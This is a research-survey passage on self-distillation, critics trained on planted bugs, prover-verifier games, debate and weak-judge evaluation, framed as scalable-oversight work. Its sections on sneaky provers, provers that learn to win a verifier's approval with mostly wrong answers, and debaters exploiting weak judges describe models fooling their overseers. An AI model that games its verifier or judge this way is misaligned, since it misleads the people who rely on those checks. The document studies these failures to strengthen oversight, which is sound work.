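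To test whether losing these words causes the drop in accuracy, Kim and colleagues trained the model with GRPO but penalized the ten words wherever they appeared, even in correct answers. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing the words does harm, but it doesn't show whether accuracy depends on expressing doubt or only on the work that follows. "Wait" often introduces a second check, so penalizing the word discourages the check too.

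### Why the method can help in chemistry

Kim and colleagues' explanation is that doubt matters most on unfamiliar problems. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test uses the same types. The programming experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing. In mathematics, the model trained on about 14,000 different problems and was tested on others.

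They checked this by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and shortened responses by up to a factor of eight. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, which were not used in training, SDPO hurt performance most when the training set was smallest. Good results on a narrow training set therefore don't show that SDPO will preserve performance on other problems. Performance seems to hold up when the test closely resembles the training problems.

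This fits Robert and Qader's rule. A student that has seen hundreds of reactions balanced can probably apply the same procedure to the next one without seeing the solution. But the idea that solves one competition problem may not help with the next, and the student still has to find a new one.

### Which tokens the training rewards

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, explain the loss of doubt token by token. For each token the student writes, they compare the two probabilities:

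u = ln [ p(token | problem, solution, text so far) / p(token | problem, text so far) ].

Self-distillation rewards the token if u is positive and penalizes it if u is negative. If the solution raises the probability of "holds" from 20% to 60%, u is 1.10. If it lowers the probability of "Wait" from 10% to 1%, u is −2.30. When a 4-billion-parameter model answered AIME 2025 problems, the rewarded tokens included "Given", "Assign" and "holds", and the penalized ones included "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively".

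The quantity u is known as pointwise mutual information. By Bayes' rule, it also measures how much the token raises the probability of the solution. Adding it up over a whole answer gives

ln P(solution | problem, answer) − ln P(solution | problem),

so the total reward depends on how strongly the finished answer points to that particular solution. The word "Wait" points to no solution, but it may begin the step that leads the student to one.

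This interpretation is exact only if the model treats the solution as ordinary evidence. Then the law of iterated expectations would apply again, and the teacher's probabilities, averaged over all the solutions it might see, would equal the student's. If some solutions made a word less likely, others would have to make it more likely, and the average correction would leave the student unchanged. But "Wait" seems to become rarer whatever the solution is. A solution in the prompt therefore both informs the model and makes it write like someone who has the answer in front of them, and the student learns to write that way.

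Shen and colleagues added the self-distillation signal to GRPO and found that it lowered the average score of all five models they tested. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with GRPO alone and 30.6% with the added signal. They then reversed the signal, rewarding the tokens that the solution makes less likely, and the average rose to 65.7%. Across the five models, the reversed signal beat GRPO by 2.1 to 11.5 points.

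These results support their account, but reversing the signal alone was not enough. The full method also caps the reward for any one word of doubt and switches the signal off when the teacher's predictions become too certain. On Qwen3-4B, a reversed signal without the cap averaged 49.5%, below the 51.3% from GRPO alone.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B by self-distillation but removed or reduced the correction wherever the student had written a word such as "wait" or "but". The student used these words almost exactly as often as before, and its accuracy did not improve. The corrections to all the other tokens may be enough to change how the student reasons. This suggests that protecting a list of words is not a remedy. It doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, who added a penalty instead of removing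 one.

### How much of the gain comes from the solution

OPSD improved mathematics scores, while Kim and colleagues found that self-distillation lowered them. Much of the disagreement comes from a setting of the Qwen3 models, which can reason at length before answering or answer directly. In OPSD, the student answers directly and the teacher scores those answers in reasoning mode, so the two differ in mode as well as in information. When Kim and colleagues repeated OPSD on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose at first and then declined. When the teacher and student both used reasoning mode, accuracy declined from the start.

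Zhang, Chow and colleagues measured the two influences separately. They collected 5,319 mathematics problems and prepared six versions of each solution, all ending with the same answer. They also trained a student whose teacher saw no solution but still used the reasoning mode. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B on problems similar to the training set, with the student reasoning at length during the test.

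| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Gain over the original model, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.7 |
| The answer only | 2.4 |
| The answer and the central method | 2.2 |
| The answer and the key steps | 2.8 |
| The answer and a polished solution | 3.1 |
| The answer and a summary of the reasoning | 2.5 |
| The answer and the complete reasoning | 2.4 |

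More than half of the largest gain was achieved without showing the teacher a solution. Showing it the polished solution added another 1.3 points, a difference that is no longer statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons. In SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, the complete reasoning added a clearer 2.0 points halfway through training, but by the end every version tested had fallen below the original model.

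The content of the solution still matters. Replacing a polished solution or a list of key steps with one from another problem lowered accuracy by about two points. The kind of answer the student wrote during training mattered more. With the same teacher and the same solutions, training helped when the student wrote short, direct answers and did harm when it wrote long, reasoned ones, in both model families. In Qwen3-1.7B before training, a teacher that had seen a solution gave the student's words of doubt a lower average probability than the student did, in both short and long answers, so this difference alone does not explain the opposite results.

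### What to show the teacher

*Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that showing the teacher the complete solution was an untested default. Robert and Qader rank the alternatives by how much each presupposes the solution. They consider the final answer the riskiest, followed by the worked solution, the reasoning without the answer, a plan, criteria for a good answer, and feedback on errors. They acknowledge that the evidence for this order is incomplete.

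Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, compared five choices of what to show the teacher, on three sizes of Qwen3. The teacher saw the full solution, the answer alone, or one of three kinds of hint that leave out the answer: the name of a suitable strategy, a description of the problem that favors no method, or the problem's category. The scores are averages over three mathematics competitions, each taken from the best point in training.

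| What the teacher saw | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Named strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Description of the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category of the problem | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The two larger models did slightly better with any of the hints than with the full solution, even though the hints averaged 18 to 39 tokens and the solutions averaged 657. The smallest model did best with the full solution, perhaps because it could not work out the steps from a brief hint. The differences were small, and the best hint depended on the model and the test. When Tian and colleagues repeated the training with three random starting points, descriptions and categories still had an average advantage in the two larger models,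 usually of about one point or less.

A much larger model wrote these hints, so its ability might have contributed. Tian and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-8B write them, and hints still beat the full solution in the two larger models. Yet at every size, the full solution changed the teacher's predictions more than anything else they showed it, so a developer can't choose what to show the teacher by picking whatever changes its predictions most.

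These experiments don't support ranking the bare answer as the greatest risk. In the larger models, it did as well as the full solution, and Zhang, Chow and colleagues found the same for the complete reasoning. Robert and Qader themselves cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which full solutions lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17%, while the answer alone left accuracy nearly unchanged. Kim and colleagues' first experiment suggests the likely reason, because the model there kept most of its uncertainty unless it had reasoning to follow.

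In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, also described in the review, showing the teacher only the final answer worked worse than showing it nothing extra. Students scored 59.5% on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, when the teacher saw the answer, 63.0% when it saw nothing extra, and 71.3% when it saw step-by-step hints without the calculations. But the teacher was a stronger model than the student, which may have affected how it used each kind of help.

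Showing the teacher feedback on the student's own work has the largest reported advantage. Kara and Ersoy had a critic model copy the correct steps of each student answer word for word and rewrite only the wrong ones in the student's style. Students whose teacher saw this critique scored 5.3 points higher than those whose teacher saw the reference solution. The reference solution changed the teacher's predictions throughout the answer, even where the student was right, while the critique changed them only at the mistakes. Part of the advantage may come from the critic's ability to find those mistakes.

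A model's average accuracy can also rise while the range of its solutions narrows. Nicolicioiu and colleagues showed the teacher correct answers drawn from the student's own attempts. According to Robert and Qader, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on single attempts from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. Common solutions are more likely to be drawn as examples, so training makes them even more common, and rare correct ones disappear.

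### Copying a stated confidence

Some students must also state how confident they are in their answers. If they learn to copy this number from a teacher that has seen the solution, it will reflect access to a solution they don't have. In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, the model was right 98% of the time with the full solution and 30% of the time without it. A teacher that accurately reported 98% confidence would train the student to claim 98% confidence in answers that are right 30% of the time.

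The coin problem arises even if the teacher perfectly judges the student's answer rather than its own. The teacher would then write "100%" after each right answer and "0%" after each wrong one. If the student is right 30% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it learns to write "100%" in 30% of cases and "0%" in the rest, although the honest statement is "30%" every time.

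In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen3-8B's stated confidence before and after self-distillation. They used SDPO and a related method, SDFT, whose teacher sees an expert's demonstration.

| Task and training | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, no training | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 points |
| Science questions, SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.1 points |
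| Science questions, SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | 12.9 points |
| Tool use, no training | 64.7% | 97.1% | 32.4 points |
| Tool use, SDFT | 67.6% | 99.6% | 32.0 points |
| Tool use, SDPO | 66.2% | 97.3% | 31.1 points |

In the figures reported by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, self-distillation raised the model's stated confidence in every case, but accuracy rose at least as much, so the gap between them narrowed. The model was already severely overconfident, and training it to copy a better-informed teacher did not correct this. The paper concludes that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse, which is more than these figures show.

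The model's stated confidence can also become less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Before training, a correct answer in the tool-use task had a 40% chance of receiving a strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one. After SDFT, the chance fell to 8.5% because the stated confidence was almost always close to 100%. This loss is not inevitable, since the same measure rose from 35% to 50% in Olmo-3-7B.

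Their remedy keeps the teacher's help with the answer but replaces the stated confidence with the student's own success rate. The student attempts each training question several times, and a program counts the correct answers. If three of eight attempts are correct, the training text states a confidence of 0.375, both in the student's answer and in the material the teacher sees. On the tool-use task, this lowered the average confidence after SDFT from 99.6% to 69.9%, while accuracy was 70.6%. With SDPO on science questions, accuracy stayed at about 80%, and the Brier penalty fell from 0.177 to 0.134.

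This target measures how often the student succeeds without the solution, so copying it teaches the student to report its own chance of success. But the program needs the correct answers to count the successes, so the confidence target depends on ground truth even though the rest of the training text comes from the teacher.

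## Critics trained on errors whose location is known

For many tasks, nobody has the correct answers, but a developer can still create a question with a known answer by putting a mistake into existing work. For example, a programmer could change one line of a long program so that it deletes the wrong file, then ask a critic (a model that looks for mistakes) to review it. The programmer may not know whether the original program was correct, but can easily tell whether the critic found the changed line.

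This advantage comes from information alone, so the critic may well be the better programmer. The information also covers only the planted mistake. If the original program had its own bug and the critic reports it, a grader who relies only on this information will count a correct finding as a false alarm.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how OpenAI used planted bugs to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4:

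1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT wrote, and describes it as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
3. The contractor compares three model-written critiques with their own description. They rate whether each critique names the planted bug, misses other serious problems, quibbles or invents problems, and how good it is overall.
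4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ranking.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Knowing the bug made contractors' comparisons of critiques more reliable. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary low-rated code was better, but agreed much more often when they had a description of a planted bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse on both planted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 rather than people graded the critiques in that comparison.

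Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT also caught more planted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching CriticGPT without this training would take a model with about 30 times as much initial training compute.

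The natural bugs in this test were ones that a contractor had already caught, so the 63% is weak evidence about bugs that people overlook. The researchers also looked for overlooked errors by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the answers rated flawless. The comparison favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had criticized, and the contractors had just read its criticism. For about three-quarters of those answers, the contractors did not agree that it had found a serious problem.

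### Real bugs and invented ones

The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, but also an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by searching over 28 candidate critiques written by CriticGPT. The search scored each candidate with a reward model, added a bonus for each passage criticized, and selected the critique with the highest total. With a larger bonus, the selected critiques caught more bugs but made more false claims.

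CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but many more than people did. Critiques edited by contractors covered about as many real bugs as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented ones. The researchers did not know which balance between catching real bugs and avoiding invented ones would be best for training ChatGPT, because testing each balance would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

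OpenAI later wrote on its alignment blog that CriticGPT had shaped its methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Its newer code reviewer can run programs and search a whole code repository. Instructions can make it report only the most critical problems or as many as possible, so the trade-off remains. GPT-5.1-Codex found more real bugs than GPT-5 and made fewer false claims, but it had special tools and repository access, so better information may explain part of the improvement.

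### What a false alarm should cost

Suppose a critic earns 1 point for flagging a wrong step, loses c points for flagging a correct one, and gets 0 for staying silent. By the earlier rule for answering or abstaining, a critic that gives the step a probability p of being wrong gains by flagging it when

p > c/(1 + c).

| Penalty c | Flagging pays if the chance of an error is | Average score for flagging everything, half the steps wrong | The same, 5% of steps wrong |
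|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | above 50% | 0.00 | −0.90 |
| 3 | above 75% | −1.00 | −2.80 |

Without a penalty for false flags, the critic's best strategy is to flag everything, however rare errors are. To learn the critic's exact estimate of how likely an error is, the developer can ask for a probability and score it with the Brier rule, using the planted errors as the true outcomes.

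That probability would still need adjusting, because training sets usually contain far more errors than ordinary work. A critic might flag 80% of wrong steps and 20% of correct ones. If half the steps are wrong, 80% of its flags are right. If 5% are wrong, it correctly flags 4% of all steps and wrongly flags 19%, so only 17% of its flags are right.

A grader who counts only planted errors also penalizes critics for reporting real errors that nobody planted. Even if a critic is 90% sure that an original line contains a bug, flagging it always loses c points. Training therefore favors reporting errors that look planted. CriticGPT's contractors could reward other real findings in their overall ratings, which should have helped. McAleese and colleagues still found that CriticGPT, when used without the search, had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

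### Critics that compete with the planter

Paying people to plant errors is slow, and a critic eventually stops improving when it trains on a fixed set of them. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. One copy, the planter, rewrites a correct step in a mathematical solution so that it contains one of five kinds of error. The other copy, the critic, reads the solution up to that point and decides whether the latest step is correct. Both copies first learned their roles from human-labeled steps.

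To check whether a planted step is wrong, a third model finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The step counts as an error only if the success rate falls from at least 75% to zero. This test requires knowing the correct final answer. It does not prove the step is wrong, because a true but distracting step could also make the third model fail every time.

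*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) describes a similar game called APRM. A program confirms each error by comparing the altered step's names, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. In both games, the critic earns 1 for a correct verdict and loses 1 for an incorrect one, so it does best by flagging steps it considers more likely wrong than right. Half the steps in APRM's training are correct, so flagging everything earns zero on average.

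The games differ in what the planter receives when the critic catches an error. The last two columns of the table give example probabilities of each outcome for a subtle change and a blatant one.

| Outcome | Planter's reward in SPC | Planter's reward in APRM | Subtle change | Blatant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic misses a real error | +1 | +1 | 40% | 10% |
| The critic catches a real error | −1 | 0 | 10% | 90% |
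| The step is still correct | −1 | −1 | 50% | 0% |

In SPC, the subtle change earns the planter −0.2 on average and the blatant one −0.8, so the planter does better with the subtle change. In APRM, the subtle change earns −0.1 and the blatant one +0.1, so the planter has a stronger incentive than in SPC to make sure the change is an error, even if that makes the change easier to catch.

Chen and colleagues tested their critic on steps that people had labeled in other models' solutions. On ProcessBench, a collection of such steps, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% after two rounds of self-play. Results on two other collections show separately how it handled correct and wrong steps.

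| Test | Before self-play | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, correct steps accepted | 67.8% | 74.8% |
| PRM800K, wrong steps caught | 74.2% | 76.9% |
| DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | 45.9% | 68.2% |
| DeltaBench, wrong steps caught | 64.0% | 52.8% |

On DeltaBench, which has longer reasoning, the critic caught fewer errors than before, and average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5% only because it raised fewer false alarms. A detection rate alone can be even more misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, with no special training, caught 95% of the wrong steps in DeltaBench but accepted only 3% of the correct ones.

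Self-play can also make a critic worse if the two sides are badly matched. After the first round, the planter fooled the updated critic only 13% of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's ProcessBench accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. The final accuracy of 77.7% came from pairing the updated planter with the older critic, which the planter fooled 32.5% of the time.

Juneja and colleagues measured how much their critic helped other models solve problems. When the critic checked each step, the models' accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average than with the best earlier critic, and 5.3 points higher on problems unlike those in training.

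Later work extends these games beyond mathematics. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), one model plants false statements and another learns to detect them. After a single round, the detector learned little from new planted statements, so the planter had to keep changing too. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model both plants bugs in software and repairs them. When the model was given plain instructions, its planted bugs shrank to superficial one-line changes. The researchers also used its failed repairs as new bugs, which are closer to the mistakes it makes naturally.

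*SWE-growth* (2026) trains the bug-planting model to favor bugs that a teacher model can repair but the student often can't. The student then solved 32.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, which was 2.8 percentage points more than with self-play alone. These two systems train models to repair bugs rather than to act as critics, so their scores don't measure false alarms.

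### From planted errors to natural ones

The most direct test of whether the skill carries over had a discouraging result. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues trained small models on worked examples of four-digit multiplication and simple Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the examples contained planted errors, each followed by a statement that a mistake had been made and then the correct step. The researchers then gave the models solutions that stopped right after an error, which was either planted or made by a model trained on error-free examples.

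On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3 recognized 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognized 100% and 78% of these, respectively, but it corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the planted ones.

The planted errors included nearly all the natural ones tested, so a lack of realism doesn't explain the drop. For each of 100 natural multiplication errors, the researchers generated 10,000 planted alternatives to the same step. Depending on the model, 95% to 99% of the natural errors exactly matched one of these alternatives. A likelier explanation is that a model makes a natural error where it finds the wrong step most plausible, while a planted error usually falls where the model would have written something else. The model can therefore learn to detect steps it finds unlikely, which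 doesn't help it catch its own mistakes. It sometimes reported a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

This result concerns models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on fixed examples to correct their own errors. A separate critic may assign low probability to another model's mistakes, which may be why the critic in *SPC*, which practiced on solutions from several model families, got better at detecting natural errors. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) also uses a single model, but without fixed examples. The model corrupts part of its own reasoning and earns a reward if it still reaches the right answer.

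A model can't deliberately plant an error that it believes is correct. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) makes a similar point about answer keys that models generate themselves. It cites a finding that tests written after a program catch 14% of its faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently, because the tests written afterward copy the program's mistakes.

Natural errors that people can't find are the hardest case for critics, and the one where they would be most useful. McAleese and colleagues sampled many solutions to difficult programming-contest problems and paired one that passed the official tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly help them. The researchers suspect that one quick critique used too little computation compared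 with the amount spent on finding the solutions.

### Provers that try to convince a verifier

A model can also argue deliberately for a wrong answer, which gives a checker practice in resisting false arguments. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had one model write solutions to grade-school math problems in two roles. The helpful prover has to reach the correct answer and the sneaky prover a wrong one. Both are trained to get a high score from a smaller model, the verifier, which learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.

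In the theoretical version, a prover always earns more for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't. Among solutions that fit, more convincing ones earn more. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, when the verifier chooses its strategy first, the game has a stable outcome if and only if the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and accepted and no prover can get a wrong solution accepted. The proof assumes that provers can write any solution, which real models can't.

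The prover's advantage here is mainly greater ability. Its reward depends on ground truth, which a program checks by comparing each answer with the correct one, so the helpful prover can't gain by arguing for a wrong answer. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a prover only for the verifier's score. The verifier had a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The prover learned to earn high scores with less than 20% of its answers correct, and the verifier remained vulnerable until the fourth round of training.

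*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports the same problem with judges that have no reference answer. During self-play, the judge's score stayed near 0.9 while accuracy barely changed. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong answers that the original judge accepted rose from 44% to 93% after one round. Judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers.

Training against a verifier made the helpful prover's solutions easier for people to check. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them faster and more accurately in later rounds. But the prover solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

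Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found an even larger loss with small models, whose accuracy was 22.3% compared with 57.0%. They avoided this loss by training one model to solve the problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check, which kept accuracy at 56.9%. Their sneaky model also received the correct answer, so it could avoid giving that answer. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

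### Debates about a text the judge can't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two models a science-fiction story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the arguments but not the story. A program marked which quotations came from the story, so the judge had some facts it could rely on. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was correct half the time.

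| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. The debaters and the strongest model judge were both GPT-4-Turbo, so the debaters' advantage over that judge was access to the story rather than greater ability.

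Neither debater gains by reporting what it believes, because each has to defend its assigned answer. The judge benefits only if the truth is easier to defend. That was true in these debates, where more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, whereas more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. An adviser that always convinced the judge would leave it right only half the time.

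Later studies suggest that access to the hidden text accounts for part of the benefit. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage. In their experiments on programming and logic, the judge saw everything, and the critic could agree with the proposed answer, so it never had to argue against its own belief. In three of five model pairings, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when the critic was added. The other two pairings showed no benefit. In those, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the work less often once it had a critique to read.

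In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also tested debates without a hidden text. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser did not help. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which was not a statistically significant drop.

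Carro and colleagues also describe work by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters with a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained through debate exploited such weaknesses less than models trained in the usual way on an AI judge's verdicts.

When debaters are assigned opposite answers, the judge also can't learn anything from whether they agree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves that a weak judge does better with two cooperating advisers than with debaters if both advisers are reasonably calibrated. Suppose two advisers who say what they believe are both right on 70% of questions, both wrong on 10%, and disagree on 20%. A judge that accepts their answer when they agree, and picks the correct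 one 55% of the time when they don't, is right on 70% + 0.2 × 55% = 81% of questions. If the advisers had to take opposite sides on every question, the same judge would be right on 55%. But when the advisers cooperate, the judge hears no argument for the correct answer on the 10% of questions where both are wrong.

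## Grading models that are better than the grader

A weak judge can rely on a planted error or a hidden text, but developers testing a new model often have neither, and the new model may be more accurate than any model available to judge it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) analyzes what goes wrong when an older model's answers replace the correct ones, and how much a few correct answers can reduce the resulting errors.

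### How a weaker judge reverses a ranking

Suppose a test has ten yes-or-no questions, and the judge is right on six. Model A is right on the same six and one more, and model B is right on the same six and three more. Their true scores are 7 and 9.

Now suppose a developer scores both models by how often they match the judge. Both match it on the six questions that everyone gets right. A also matches it on the three questions A gets wrong, because the judge gets those wrong too and a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. A therefore scores 9. B gets only one question wrong, which the judge also gets wrong, so B scores 7. The better model scores lower because a model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

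The general proof follows the same steps. Let j be the judge's accuracy, and let a be the accuracy of a model that is right wherever the judge is. The two agree on the questions the judge gets right, a share j, and on those the model gets wrong, a share 1 − a. The judge therefore gives the model a score of j + 1 − a, which falls as the model improves.

The opposite happens if the judge is right on every question that either model gets right. Suppose the judge is right on nine of the ten questions, A on five of those nine, and B on seven. On the tenth question, both models give the same wrong answer as the judge, so they score 6 and 8. The order and the gap are correct, but both scores are one point too high.

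If the judge's errors are independent of the model's, the judge and the model are both right on a share ja of the questions and both wrong on a share (1 − j)(1 − a). The table compares the three cases.

| Relation between judge and model | Judged score on yes-or-no questions | Effect on a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right wherever the judge is | 1 + j − a | Reversed |
| The judge is right wherever the model is | 1 − j + a | Preserved, with every score too high by 1 − j |
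| Their errors are independent | 1 − j + (2j − 1)a | Preserved if j is above one half, with smaller gaps |

With more than two options, the judge and the model can give different wrong answers, which weakens the reversal but doesn't restore the true order. If A and B never repeat the judge's wrong answers, they tie at 6.

Real models fall between these cases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3-70B's answers to rank the ten best models on a public leaderboard. The judge was right 79% of the time but badly scrambled the order. An artificial judge that was right only 60% of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, preserved the order almost perfectly. The accuracy of a ranking therefore depends on which mistakes the judge shares with the models, as well as how many it makes.

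High agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. A judge that correctly grades 85% of each model's answers may overstate one model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and understate another's by 15. Without further assumptions, the developer can trust the judge's ranking only if the models differ by more than 30 points. The best models usually differ by a few points, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99%.

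Using a stronger model as the reference brings grading closer to the favorable case. Luthra, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis*, tested whether a small model improved when a program stored corrections to its past mistakes and showed it the relevant ones. The tasks came from computer security, such as sorting emails into phishing, spam and harmless messages. Improvement measured against a larger model's answers correlated with improvement measured against the correct answers. A judge about as strong as the model it graded gave no usable signal.

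### Correcting the judge with a few true labels

If people check a small sample of the answers, a developer can measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose the judge accepts 78% of 10,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 200, it accepts 80%, while people accept 71%. The judge is too generous by about 9 points, so the corrected estimate is 69%. In symbols, the estimate is

(average judge score on the large set) + (average of true score − judge score on the small set).

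Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average however bad the judge is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this holds for samples of any size. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search engines, where people label single documents but the developer wants a score for each query.

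A bad judge makes the estimate noisier. When the unlabeled set is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small human-labeled set, and it grows as the judge's error varies more from answer to answer. A refined version of the method gives the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative, so in theory the estimate is never noisier than one from the human labels alone.

The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using only these scores can make the human labels worth more than

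1/(1 − ρ²)

times their number. A correlation of 0.5 makes 200 labels worth at most 267, while a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth up to 1,053. The quantity ρ² is the share of the variation in true scores that the judge's verdicts account for. The developer still has to estimate the rest from human labels, however many answers the judge reads.

Agreement is a poor guide to this correlation. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 95% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong.

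### Why the saving stops at half

Dorner and colleagues' main result applies to a judge whose verdicts are wrong at least as often as the model's answers. On yes-or-no questions, any judge that is no more accurate than the model meets this condition. If such a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the human labels.

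To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 answers and the judge gives ten wrong verdicts. In the best case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten right ones. The 80 answers it accepts are then all right. Half of the 20 it rejects are also right, but we can't tell which from its verdicts.

A yes-or-no quantity with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Before the judge's verdicts, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per answer. Afterward, only the rejected fifth of answers contributes, which leaves 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The labels are therefore worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 times as many labels used without the judge. For any model accuracy a of at least one half, the limit on this ratio is 2a, which approaches 2 as accuracy approaches 1.

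When a yes-or-no model is right wherever the judge is, as A and B were, the limit is only 1.125, so the judge saves at most 11% of the labels. A better judge can save more. The limit is four if the judge makes at least half as many mistakes as the model, and eight if it makes at least a quarter as many.

The factor measured on existing models was mostly below two. On MMLU, it was often far below two and exceeded two only when the strongest models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama-3-70B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced experts in choosing between two chatbot answers, the factor came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it.

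Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, the factor rose for every model. It slightly exceeded two for Llama-3-70B, which was about 5 points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate than the judge.

The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as it can be with an answer key, because a judge can then be more accurate at checking than the model is at answering. Dorner and colleagues also assume that the developer picks the answers to label at random. They separated MMLU into its 57 subjects, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some of them. When GPT-4 judged the two stronger models, no subject had a factor above two.

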